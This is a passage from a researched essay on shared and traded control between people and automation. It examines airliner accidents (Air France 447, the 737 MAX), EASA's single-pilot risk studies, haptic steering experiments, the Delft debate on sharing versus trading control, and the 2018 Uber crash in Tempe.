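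Mindell's position is stronger as a set of questions than as a denial that autonomy exists. He asks where the people are, which people they are, what they are doing and when. The answers can change, and a forecast about them can be wrong. One version of the permanence claim is such a forecast: where conditions change unpredictably and the machine has no safe way to stop, people will keep acting, supervising or waiting on call during the job. If that is right, people should stay longest in an aircraft in flight and disappear soonest from a train on a closed track.

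## Airliners: pilots and flight automation

Airliners should be the strongest case for the claim that shared control is here to stay, because over an ocean the nearest runway may be hours away. They are also highly automated, and accident investigators have recorded in detail how pilots and automation succeed or fail at working together.

### Who controls what on a flight

The automation on a modern airliner roughly follows the operational, tactical and strategic layers of a task. Flight-control computers handle the lowest, operational layer. On a "fly-by-wire" aircraft such as the Airbus A330, the pilot moves a small stick to request a manoeuvre, and the computers work out how far to move each surface on the wings and tail. They normally also enforce limits. If the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the wings produce as much lift as they safely can, but the computers prevent a stall,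 in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

The autopilot works above this layer. It can hold a heading or height, or follow a route, while the autothrust adjusts the engines to keep the right speed. The flight management system stores the route, the expected winds, the aircraft's weight and the most economical heights and speeds. Pilots can let the autopilot take its targets from this system or set their own on a panel below the windscreen.

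Two pilots do the work that isn't automated. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the instruments, checks what the pilot flying does and usually works the radio. The captain and the first officer can each take either role, but the captain stays in command.

Before departure, the crew enter the route and weights into the flight management system and check each other's entries. The pilot flying normally takes off by hand, while the pilot monitoring calls out the speeds, including the speed above which it is too late to stop on the runway. Soon after take-off, the pilot flying engages the autopilot, and from then on the pilots mostly steer by changing its targets. If an air traffic controller tells them to turn, one pilot dials in the new heading and the other confirms it.

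In cruise, the pilots supervise the automation. They compare the fuel remaining with the plan, look for storms on the radar and keep track of which airports they could reach. On some newer aircraft, the autopilot can fly the avoidance manoeuvre when another aircraft comes too close. On most flights, the pilot flying disconnects the autopilot during the final approach and lands by hand. In thick fog, the autopilot can land the aircraft if the runway has suitable radio equipment, but the pilots still watch for faults and are ready to abandon the landing. After landing, the pilots steer the aircraft to the gate.

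Pilots therefore act at the start and end of the flight and supervise in between. Most of this is traded or supervisory control. Flying by hand through the flight-control computers comes closest to shared control in the strict sense, because the pilot and the computers influence the same control surfaces at the same time.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009. It crashed into the Atlantic a few hours later, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, the accident began when ice crystals blocked the Pitot probes, small tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air.

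| Time (UTC, 1 June) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 02:02 | The captain leaves the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots stay at the controls. |
| 02:10:05 | The speed readings disagree and the autopilot disconnects, followed by the autothrust. The pilot flying takes over by hand and pulls the nose up. |
| 02:10:51 | A stall warning begins to sound continuously. The pilot flying adds power but keeps pulling back. The aircraft climbs to about 38,000 feet, stalls and starts to fall. |
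| About 02:11:40 | The captain returns. At almost the same moment, the stall warning stops. |
| 02:14:28 | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the water. |

The loss of reliable speed readings also changed the flight-control rules, which was harder to notice than the autopilot switching off. The flight-control computers need the airspeed to enforce their limits, so when the readings disagreed, the computers switched from "normal law", which prevents a stall, to "alternate law", which does not. The co-pilots had to fly by hand without that protection, at high altitude, at night and in turbulence. The pilot monitoring read out "alternate law", so at least one of them had seen which mode the aircraft was in, but neither seems to have worked out what it meant for the way they were flying.

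Airlines' procedure for unreliable airspeed was to hold a known nose angle and engine power until the readings came back. The BEA found that the crew never connected the loss of the speed display with this procedure. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) also quotes the BEA's finding of "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The probes recovered within about a minute. If the pilots had kept the nose and the power roughly where they were, the aircraft would probably have flown on safely.

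Some of the signals they received were unhelpful. The computers rejected the data behind the stall warning whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, because such a low reading normally means the aircraft is on the ground or the sensor is faulty. The aircraft was falling so steeply that the measured speed dropped below this limit, and the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning came back. The two control sticks on an A330 also move independently, so the pilot monitoring couldn't feel that his colleague was pulling back.

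The accident fits Bainbridge's ironies, since the pilots had to take over abruptly with little recent practice at the task. It is less clear which side of the argument about permanence it supports. The automation reached its limit and needed people, as supporters of permanent shared control would expect, but the pilots then stalled an aircraft that could still fly. Other crews had handled the same fault safely in cruise, so failure was not inevitable. However, the correct response was to hold a fixed nose angle and power setting, which a computer could do easily.

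### The 737 MAX and Norman's diagnosis

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots and the automation shared control without cooperating, and the automation kept acting when it should have stopped. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. Boeing had added software called MCAS that used the tail to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. The Ethiopian crew had received instructions that Boeing issued after the first crash, but could not recover in time.

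Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist then at the University of California, San Diego, had already argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that the trouble lay in poor feedback and in automation of "an intermediate level of intelligence". Such automation can take over the work in normal conditions, but it can't handle every abnormal one or keep people informed as a human colleague would. Norman was arguing against the view, which many people take from accidents like these, that aircraft have too much automation.

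One of his examples is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that slowly lost power from its outer right engine in 1985. The loss tended to turn the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot corrected for this more and more as the power fell, until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled over and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it, badly damaged. Because the autopilot had compensated so smoothly, the crew noticed the problem only when they had almost no time left to diagnose it.

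Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain would still not have been flying the plane, but the first officer would probably have remarked that he was having to correct more and more, and wondered aloud why. That remark would have started the crew looking for a cause well before the dive.

The 747's crew could have seen the problem, because the autopilot was turning the same control wheel that they used. But pilots who have other things to look at may miss such a cue. Norman took part in an informal simulator re-enactment of another incident, in which an autopilot had masked a fuel leak. The flight engineer missed the turned wheel even though he had read the report of the original incident.

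Designers understandably leave out feedback, because the automation works without it. An engineer asked to build a device that keeps the wings level has finished when the wings stay level. Norman thought that adding more alarms wouldn't solve the problem, because a buzzer for every instrument irritates people as much as it informs them. A programmer could easily write a check for unusual wheel movements or a falling fuel level. But the next fault would involve a different system, and in 1989 nobody knew how to build a machine that would detect oddities in general and report them at the right moment. Until someone did, he thought, designers should make automation either more intelligent or less intelligent.

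His diagnosis fits the 737 MAX well. MCAS had enough authority to move the tail, but it did not compare the aircraft's two sensors or show the pilots a message about what it was doing. The diagnosis only partly fits Air France 447. The stall warning's misleading silence was a failure of feedback, but the warning had earlier sounded continuously for 54 seconds and the pilots had not responded correctly. They could not make sense of the information they already had, so more might not have helped.

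Some researchers have tried to supply feedback through the pilot's hands. *Shared and cooperative control of ground and air vehicles* (Flemisch, Canpolat and colleagues, 2017) describes an experimental version of H-Mode for aircraft. On a loose rein, the automation flies each manoeuvre but the pilot decides when to start the next, so the pilot always has something to do and knows what is coming. On a tight rein, the pilot flies and the automation intervenes only when it predicts danger, partly by changing the feel of the controls. This is closer to shared control in the strict sense than anything on the flight decks described above.

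Norman conceded that people would be unnecessary if equipment never failed and could handle every situation. His case for feedback holds only while equipment can fail or meet situations it can't handle, so it supports the design claim but not the claim that pilots will stay.

### Could one pilot be enough?

Norman mentioned in passing that airliners had recently gone from three crew members to two, and that "most of the time, only one is really necessary". Manufacturers have since proposed an arrangement based on the same idea, known as extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot stays at the controls during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. Long-haul flights often carry extra pilots so that everyone gets some rest, and the proposal could reduce the number of extra pilots. A more distant idea is to have one pilot for the whole flight.

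EU rules do not allow either. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), commercial flights need two pilots at the controls if the aircraft has more than nine passenger seats or is a turbojet. A pilot may already nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies alone, which is called controlled rest. The new arrangement would leave one pilot alone for 120 to 150 minutes.

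EASA commissioned a study to find out whether letting one pilot sleep during part of a flight would be as safe as flying with two pilots throughout. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes how a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre listed about 25 situations, from a radio call to an engine failure, and worked out what would change in each if one pilot were asleep. The group also reviewed earlier studies, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed European pilots and ran two simulator experiments.

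In the first experiment, reported in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Each crew faced two problems while only one pilot was at the controls. In one, a passenger fell ill and eventually had a heart attack, and in the other, two hydraulic systems failed. That pilot could call the other back at any time, but the returning pilot was supposed to spend 15 minutes recovering from sleep before helping.

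The pilots flying alone coped, but some barely managed. After the hydraulic failures, three of the nine rated their mental workload between 8 and 10 out of 10, while another rated it close to zero. One switched off the autopilot by accident and noticed only because this set off a second warning. Several said the task would have been much harder in an older Airbus with less robust automation. Another pilot, dealing with the sick passenger, chose to divert to Lisbon without realising the airport had closed because of strong crosswinds. He discovered the mistake while explaining his decision to the captain, who had just returned.

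This closely resembles Norman's thought experiment, because telling a colleague exposed the error. The researchers suggested that a pilot flying alone could explain the problem aloud to a rubber duck on top of the instrument panel. But a duck can't question a bad explanation, and nearly all the participants worried about losing the second pilot's checks. A second pilot may not catch every error either. Three crews left the engines' reverse thrust out of their landing calculations, and so chose to fly about an hour further to London with two hydraulic systems out. The researchers could not tell whether the crews had left it out on purpose.

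The returning pilot broke the 15-minute rule by helping early in five of the nine runs with the sick passenger and six of the nine with the hydraulic failures. The returning pilots had little reason to feel groggy, because they had not slept. The researchers had only walked them to a briefing room or a coffee bar. But several said that a fixed recovery time would be unrealistic on a real flight too, especially for a captain who had to sit and watch.

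The second experiment, reported by Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*, did let people sleep. It brought five crews to an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig at three in the morning. In three crews, the resting pilot was woken 67 minutes into the rest period because the destination airport had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. These crews dealt with the fire as quickly as the other two, whose resting pilot had woken on schedule well before it. But one of the three woken pilots felt unfit to act, and his colleague completed the drill alone.

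The pilots left alone on duty may be the bigger worry. They reported being bored, and four of the five crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was alone. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The proposal would give pilots more of the long, quiet monitoring that Bainbridge warned about, with nobody in the next seat to notice a lapse. Fourteen crews are enough to show that these problems can occur, but far too few to estimate how often they would occur in service.

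Rutten and colleagues also found problems without needing a simulator. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person can act usefully for only about 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time. The pilot at the controls would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, although the average healthy pilot needs the toilet after a little more than two hours.

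Illness at the controls was even harder to detect with instruments. Pilots notice when a colleague stops making sense, turns pale or starts to sweat, and they can ask what is wrong. The researchers found no instrument that did this as well. They wanted any replacement to detect illness as quickly as a fellow pilot, who took 90 seconds on average in a 1971 simulator study, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes.

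Human colleagues may be a strange standard to set for detecting a sick pilot. Norman cites what appears to be the same United Airlines study, in which captains pretended to become subtly ill during an approach. In a quarter of the cases the aircraft "hit the ground", so human colleagues were not very good at detecting illness on an approach, where seconds count. In cruise, with the autopilot holding the aircraft steady, a slower detector might be good enough, unless the sick pilot was also pressing buttons.

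The study concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than saying that flying with one pilot in cruise is less safe. The researchers started from today's cockpit, and manufacturers had not given them details of the systems under development to support the lone pilot. The result puts the burden of proof on the manufacturers, as aviation regulators usually do.

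### What manufacturers and unions say

The manufacturers argue that automation already handles long stretches of cruise, and that better systems, procedures and training can make up for the missing pilot. Two pilots who take turns sleeping might also be fresher for the landing, although the study could not establish this.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots across Europe, says history shows that safety tends to suffer when economic gain becomes the main goal. Pilots have an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, and manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft that are cheaper to run, so neither side's motives settle the question. The size of the saving is also uncertain. Rutten and colleagues expected no real economic benefit, assuming that the legal limits on pilots' working hours would stay as they are.

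If regulators relaxed those limits, an airline might plan a flight so tightly that it could reach its destination only if both pilots got their full rest. A pilot who called the other back early would then force the aircraft to land somewhere else. Participants in the Munich trials feared that this would make them hesitate to call, and first officers were already uneasy about waking a captain for something that might turn out to be minor. Early calls for help were one of the things that kept workload down in those trials, so pressure not to call would undermine the arrangement.

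The unions welcomed the study but did not consider the matter closed. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, as calling the study "not a final verdict" but a reminder that safety comes before commercial convenience.

### A small aircraft that landed itself

Automation has gone further in small aircraft, because many fly with only one pilot and nobody else on board can take over if that pilot collapses. The electronics company Garmin sells a system for this situation called Autoland. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start on its own if it detects that something is badly wrong. It then picks a suitable airport, announces its plan over the radio, flies there, lands and stops on the runway.

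Garmin Autoland's first confirmed use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A twin-engined Beechcraft King Air with two pilots on board lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. According to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, this happened at 23,000 feet and the system activated automatically. It landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, with no injuries. The headline of Denver7's *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated technology* attributed the landing to pilot incapacitation, but the operator later corrected this. The pilots were conscious, and after some confusion they chose to monitor the system and leave it on because the flying conditions were complex.

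The system did all the flying after it took over, but this was still supervisory control because two trained people were watching and could have switched it off. Air traffic controllers also have to keep other aircraft out of the way when the system announces a landing. If the pilots had been unconscious, which is the situation the system is designed for, nobody on board would have been acting or supervising.

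One landing is little evidence of reliability, but it weakens the argument that people must stay in aircraft because an aircraft has no safe way to stop. Autoland offers something like a safe stop, at least for a small aircraft within reach of a suitable runway. An airliner halfway across an ocean would first have to fly itself for hours, possibly while the fault that caused the emergency got worse.

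The proposal for airliners could use the same idea as a backup. Rutten and colleagues require automation to keep the aircraft stable if the pilot at the controls becomes ill, until the resting pilot takes over. An automatic landing would also cover the case where neither pilot could fly. It would not prevent wrong decisions by a pilot who was awake and well but had no one to check them.

### Where the rules stand

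The two-pilot rule remains in force in the EU. As of June 2026, EASA said that cockpit technology needed more development before it would further explore flights with one pilot at the controls. Its rulemaking now focuses on trying out new technology in two-pilot cockpits. In the longer term, EASA envisages a "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce workload, monitor the crew's alertness and detect incapacitation. Manufacturers would first have to show from experience with two-pilot crews that this equipment improves safety. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) described the halt as temporary and predicted that Airbus would continue its own research.

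EASA also sorts artificial intelligence in aviation into three broad levels. The first covers software that assists a person. The second is human-AI teaming, which EASA divides into cooperation, where the software helps a person reach that person's goal, and collaboration, where the two pursue a common goal and can adjust who does what. The third covers software that decides and acts largely by itself, with or without someone supervising. This level would include a cockpit with no human role, although EASA's rules for airliners still require two pilots.

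Testing the technology with two pilots makes sense because it produces evidence without removing anyone from the cockpit. It also makes single-pilot flights harder for manufacturers to justify. If a system that detects drowsiness or checks a pilot's entries works well, it will make two-pilot flights safer too, and a lone pilot with the same equipment will have to match that higher standard. Removing the second pilot would be justified only if that pilot added almost nothing to what the equipment already does, but in the simulators the second pilot still caught mistakes.

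## Cars that share the driving with a driver

A driver who takes over from steering software may have only a few seconds to do so, and has a driving licence rather than an airline pilot's years of training. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot also usually has a colleague in the next seat. Some engineers respond that the driver and the software should steer together. Others would rather have them take turns, and expect the software's turns to get longer.

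### What each level asks of the driver

Carmakers and regulators describe automated cars with a six-level scale from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by the engineering standards body SAE International. The levels depend on how much of the driving the system does and what remains for the driver.

| Level | What the system does | What the driver does |
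|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or manages the speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and manages the speed | Watches the road throughout and steps in when necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving within its operating domain | May do something else, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its operating domain, and reaches a safe state by itself if it can't go on | Nothing within that domain |
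| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

The driver's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3, from supervising to being on call. A Level 3 system relies on the driver to take over when requested, while a Level 4 system must handle the situation even if the driver doesn't respond. According to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a main purpose of the 2021 revision was to clarify the distinction between Levels 3 and 4.

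Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* that the scale leaves out strategic decisions, such as how to get from one place to another. It also treats crash avoidance separately, so a car at any level may have automatic emergency braking.

Most driving automation on sale works at Level 2, according to George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. Cars therefore support the claim that shared control is common, at least in the loose sense of the term. But a car's level does not show whether the driver and the system share the steering or trade it. A Level 2 car might keep steering while the driver nudges the wheel, or it might stop as soon as the driver pushes. Marcano and colleagues found that most of the advanced systems trade control. The milder lane-keeping assistance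 in some cars, which gently pushes the wheel to guide the car towards the middle of the lane, is sharing in the strict sense.

### Two torques on one wheel

In haptic shared control, a motor turns the same steering wheel that the driver is holding, so the driver can feel what the motor is doing and the system can sense what the driver is doing. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical design. The software picks a path and calculates the wheel angle that would take the car to a point three metres ahead on it. The motor applies a torque proportional to the difference between that angle and the actual one, which feels like a spring to the driver. The driver's arms act as a second spring, which gets stiffer the harder the driver grips.

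Suppose that the automation wants to turn the wheel 10 degrees to pass a parked van. It pulls with a stiffness of 0.1 newton metres (Nm) for every degree that the wheel is short of its target. The driver wants to go straight on, at 0 degrees, and resists with a stiffness of 0.3 Nm per degree. Ignoring any other torques, the wheel settles where the two pulls are equal:

0.1 × (10 − angle) = 0.3 × angle, which gives an angle of 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 degrees.

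Now the driver's attention wanders and their grip loosens, and their stiffness falls to 0.02. The wheel settles at 1 ÷ 0.12, or about 8.3 degrees. Engineers often describe the result as a weighted average of the two parties' commands. The automation's weight has risen from 25 to 83 per cent, although the automation itself has not changed.

Authority in such a system is a ratio, and a driver can lose it without deciding to and without any signal that it has gone. The driver also feels less through the wheel. Each side applies 0.75 Nm of torque in the first case but only about 0.17 Nm in the second, so a driver who has stopped paying attention gets only a very faint hint that the car is going somewhere unexpected. This is good if the automation is right about the van, but bad if it has mistaken a shadow for one.

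Designers can choose the automation's stiffness but not the driver's. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested two settings, equivalent to about 0.10 and 0.32 Nm per degree. With the stiffer setting, the wheel would turn to 5.2 degrees even against the firm driver in the example, more than half the angle the automation was aiming for. The software can also adapt to the driver. *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020) describes simulations in which the automation yields when the driver's steering is enough to avoid an obstacle and takes more authority when it is not. Adapting is difficult because a firm grip can belong to a confident driver or to a frightened one who is steering the wrong way.

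The driver's control also depends on the mechanical link between the wheel and the car. According to Marcano and colleagues, a driver whose wheel is physically connected to the car can override the computer by pushing hard enough. If the car steers by wire, the computer can blend the two commands and decide the final one. Even with a direct link, the wheel conveys only part of what the driver would want to know. *Complementing Haptic Shared Control With Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance* (Vreugdenhil, Barendswaard and colleagues, 2019) notes that the wheel's torque communicates what the automation is doing now but not what it plans to do in a few seconds.

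### Six pitfalls

Three researchers spent about ten years debating in front of students at Delft University of Technology whether drivers and cars should share control or trade it. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) is the published version, in which each argues in his own name. De Winter opens with six pitfalls of automation, all of which his opponent accepts.

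Drivers who share the driving with a car's automation can lose situation awareness or mode awareness, and several studies have found them unsure which of the car's functions were running. The evidence on situation awareness is mixed, though. Drivers with a reason to stay attentive sometimes notice more when the automation is on, probably because they have less steering to do.

Drivers may also lose skill. Anecdotes seem common, but few studies have tested this directly, because people would have to agree to drive with or without automation for a long time. In a 1958 laboratory experiment, people learned to keep a model aircraft level and then did not practise for a year or two. They performed worse when they returned and took about 15 minutes to recover, which is fast enough for a refresher course but much too slow for a takeover. A more recent simulator study found that short-haul pilots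 flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, but the two groups flew different aircraft, which could also explain the result.

The driver's workload also becomes uneven, with too little to do for most of the trip and too much when something fails. The psychologist Paul Fitts pointed out in 1951 that at the busiest times, telephone operators still connected most calls, while automatic exchanges sometimes broke down completely. Someone supervising a machine has to handle that kind of breakdown.

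The remaining pitfalls concern how people use automation:

- **Behavioural adaptation:** people spend some of the extra safety on something else. Ships sailed faster once they had radar, and drivers in a simulator went faster with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead.
- **Misuse:** people rely on automation more than it deserves. In one takeover experiment, drivers braked later if the automation had always worked than if it had worked half the time.
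- **Disuse:** people switch off automation that would help them, often after false alarms. Drivers who left lane-keeping assistance off told researchers that they could stay in the lane by themselves, or that the system annoyed them.

Misuse and disuse are hard to reduce together because drivers are more likely to leave a reliable system on, but also more likely to stop checking it.

### The argument for sharing

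Abbink blames these pitfalls on trading control rather than on automation itself. He argues that trading works in aviation because airlines select pilots, train them and pair them, and because pilots usually have time to think. Drivers are mostly amateurs who would reach the limits of their automation more often and with less time to respond. He also doubts that cars will stop needing drivers soon. The main developers of driverless cars still relied on test drivers in 2020, and had to suspend testing when the Covid-19 pandemic kept those drivers at home.

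His alternative is for the driver to keep steering with the automation's help. A driver who can feel what the automation is doing should know that it is on, sense when its confidence is low, stay in practice and not be tempted to read. The driver can also correct it without turning it off. His most striking evidence is a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, in which the sensors failed just before a bend without alerting the driver. The drivers who had shared control stayed on the road, and all those who had left the steering to the automation ran off it.

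However, Abbink's support for shared control depends on who is responsible. He thinks trading control is the best solution if a carmaker trusts its automation enough to accept responsibility for what happens while it is on. He wants shared control for as long as the driver is legally responsible. His position is a version of the design claim and gives little support to the claim that shared control is permanent.

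### The argument for trading

De Winter replies that a driver who stays involved will also keep making human mistakes. Sharing control has only small benefits in ordinary driving. In a simulator, drivers on a narrow road strayed an average of 7.4 centimetres from the middle of the lane with haptic guidance and 8.7 without it. Software holds a lane better than people do, so if accuracy were the goal, there would be no need for a driver.

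Sharing control also has some of the same pitfalls. In the narrow-road experiment, drivers averaged 113 km/h with guidance and 106 without it, although reducing the guidance above a certain speed prevented the increase. Research on motor learning suggests that physically guiding people's movements can hamper learning, so sharing control may not preserve skill. When the driver and the system agree, the guidance forces can be too faint to feel, leaving the driver unsure whether the system is on. If the software starts to overtake while the driver means to stay behind, they will steer against each other. De Winter also observes that horse riding, the inspiration for H-Mode, is difficult and injures many people.

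He thinks the failure just before a bend was a very unlucky combination of events. To weigh such failures against the accidents that automation prevents, he uses the emergency steering experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, in which 48 people drove a simulator at a fixed 60 km/h. Pedestrians, deer or other vehicles entered the lane about one second before the car would hit them, and the automation swerved to the left. For a third of the drivers, the steering wheel stopped controlling the car during the swerve. The others shared control with either the stiff or the weak automation. For each driver, the automation handled eight obstacles correctly and then failed once without warning. The table shows the collisions.

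| Who steered | Automation swerved correctly | Automation did nothing | Automation swerved into oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation alone | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Driver with stiff automation | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Driver with weak automation | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The automation did best alone when it was right, but when it swerved wrongly, the drivers with the most authority did best. When it did nothing, the differences could have been due to chance.

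De Winter then imagines 1,000 emergencies in which the automation is right 99 per cent of the time and swerves into traffic the rest of the time. There would be about 10 collisions with the automation alone, 55 with stiff sharing and 228 with weak sharing. Even if the automation were wrong a quarter of the time, it would have slightly fewer collisions on its own.

This calculation treats wrong swerves as a proportion of emergencies. But in the experiment, the automation swerved into traffic when there was no obstacle, which is the situation a car is in nearly all the time. If false swerves are counted separately, the automation alone loses its advantage once there are about 370 of them for every 1,000 real emergencies. Most drivers rarely need to swerve to avoid a serious crash, so even an uncommon fault might reach that rate. The threshold is very rough because each failure figure comes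 from only eight drivers.

The two also disagree about automatic emergency braking, which de Winter counts as a success for trading. Abbink leaves it out because it acts only at the last moment, when people can't react fast enough, and because drivers don't keep accelerating in the expectation that it will brake for them. De Winter accuses him of redefining the question to exclude a counterexample. That is a little unfair, since the 2018 definition of shared control, which de Winter helped to write, already excluded tasks that one party could not do alone. More importantly, the pitfalls of trading mostly appear when the machine hands control to a person who may not be ready, and emergency braking hands control from the person to the machine.

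### What Petermeijer makes of it

Petermeijer accuses both Abbink and De Winter of picking convenient results. Abbink has little evidence that drivers with their hands on the wheel are also thinking about the road. De Winter argues from the number of accidents that human error causes, but the law makes drivers responsible for controlling the car, so a car that works as designed is never blamed.

Petermeijer thinks De Winter has in mind roads where the automation can cope, while Abbink is thinking of roads where it often can't. On a motorway with clear markings, the system can detect problems early and alert the driver, so trading control works well. In busier surroundings, the amount of warning is unpredictable, and sharing control is safer because the driver is already steering. In the most complex surroundings, such as crowded city centres, Petermeijer expects even sharing to fail and the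 driver to take over completely. He drew this as three curves of performance against complexity, which the article calls hypothetical.

The compromise is sensible, but "complexity" can describe either the road or the decision. A busy junction may be complex while the decision to brake for a stopped lorry is simple. The system's ability to recognise its own limits in time matters more, as Abbink and colleagues recognised in 2018, and a quiet country road on which it sometimes fails to detect motorcycles would be a bad place to trade control. Petermeijer also expects the curves to move. As automation improves, trading will become suitable for more roads, and once cars can hand over safely there will be less need for sharing. He notes that both his colleagues regard a fully autonomous car as a desirable goal, so all three see shared control as a way of managing imperfect automation.

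### Comparing the two directly

Most research on handing control back to a driver has assumed that the car and driver trade control. De Winter and colleagues mention a review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from a Level 3 system. A common conclusion is that seven seconds' warning is enough for drivers to take over, but Van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, cites research in which they needed up to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

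Van Dintel tested whether sharing control would help during those unsteady seconds. Thirty people sat in a moving simulator and played Angry Birds while the car drove itself at 100 km/h on a three-lane motorway. From time to time a stationary car appeared ahead, and a beep and a flashing icon signalled them to take over, with five or seven seconds to go. In one session they got full control the moment they stepped in. In the other, the automation stayed on at reduced strength and helped them change lane. Each person took over ten times per session, for a total of 600 takeovers.

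Four of these takeovers ended in a collision when the car handed over fully, and one did when it shared control. Five collisions are too few to prove much, but with sharing, drivers also kept a steadier path, moved sideways more gently and got clear of the obstacle's path earlier. However, they passed closer to the stationary car, and they fought the automation more when they had only five seconds' warning. This was probably because the software always planned a four-second lane change. A driver who took two seconds to react to a five-second warning had only three left, so the automation was still guiding the car across when the driver needed to be out of the way. Because of a fault in the experiment, drivers got only five seconds' warning in 45 of the 150 full handovers that should have had seven, and van Dintel analysed those with the five-second group.

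George and colleagues studied failures that come without warning. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual-reality headsets and steered along a two-way country road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower traffic. They had been told that the system might make detection errors and that they should step in. In every automated run, the car steered toward a collision with a motorcyclist. Each participant did four runs with shared steering and four with traded steering. In traded steering, the automation disengaged when the driver pressed the wheel and gradually re-engaged a second or more after the driver stopped.

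With shared control, drivers responded much sooner, kept a somewhat larger margin from the motorcyclist, measured as time to collision, and used less peak force. The difference in response times may be exaggerated because the researchers measured them differently in the two conditions. With sharing, a response began when the driver's torque opposed the automation's, so a driver who was only holding the wheel straight might have been counted as responding immediately. The safety margin is better evidence because it doesn't have this problem. George and colleagues consider the results preliminary because their participants were few and similar to one another, and neither version had the warnings or refinements of a commercial system.

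Drivers' feelings were a poor guide to their safety. Those who reacted later tended to report more control. Drivers felt that the car understood them better when there was less conflict at the wheel, although it was only following a recorded path. When control was traded, some felt less responsible while they were not steering, as one would expect, but one driver also felt less responsible when sharing control, because the wheel had forced certain moves. A law that holds drivers responsible will sometimes do so when they felt that the car was steering.

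### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The best-documented failure of a person supervising an automated car happened during a test. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. At 9:58 p.m., a modified Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a dry road with street lighting. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel in case it failed.

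The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the investigators' finding that the software tracked her until the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It kept reclassifying her. According to *Blind Spot*, a short account of the last seconds, it restarted its tracking each time, so it did not detect that she was moving into the car's path.

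With 1.5 seconds left, the car's software planned to steer round an object it had classified as stationary. It then identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan. According to Smart Cities Dive, it recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's developers had disabled the software's emergency steering and braking because these functions behaved erratically, and Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever the computer was driving. The car therefore only began to slow gently. It alerted the operator about a fifth of a second before it hit Herzberg.

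The operator had been looking down towards where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video. The investigators' finding of probable cause begins with her failure to watch the road, but Uber had made nearly everything depend on her. Less than five months earlier, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. A second operator might have noticed her looking down. The unit running the tests also had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. She had been driving for about 19 minutes that evening, less than the half-hour that Bainbridge thought people could keep up a dull watch.

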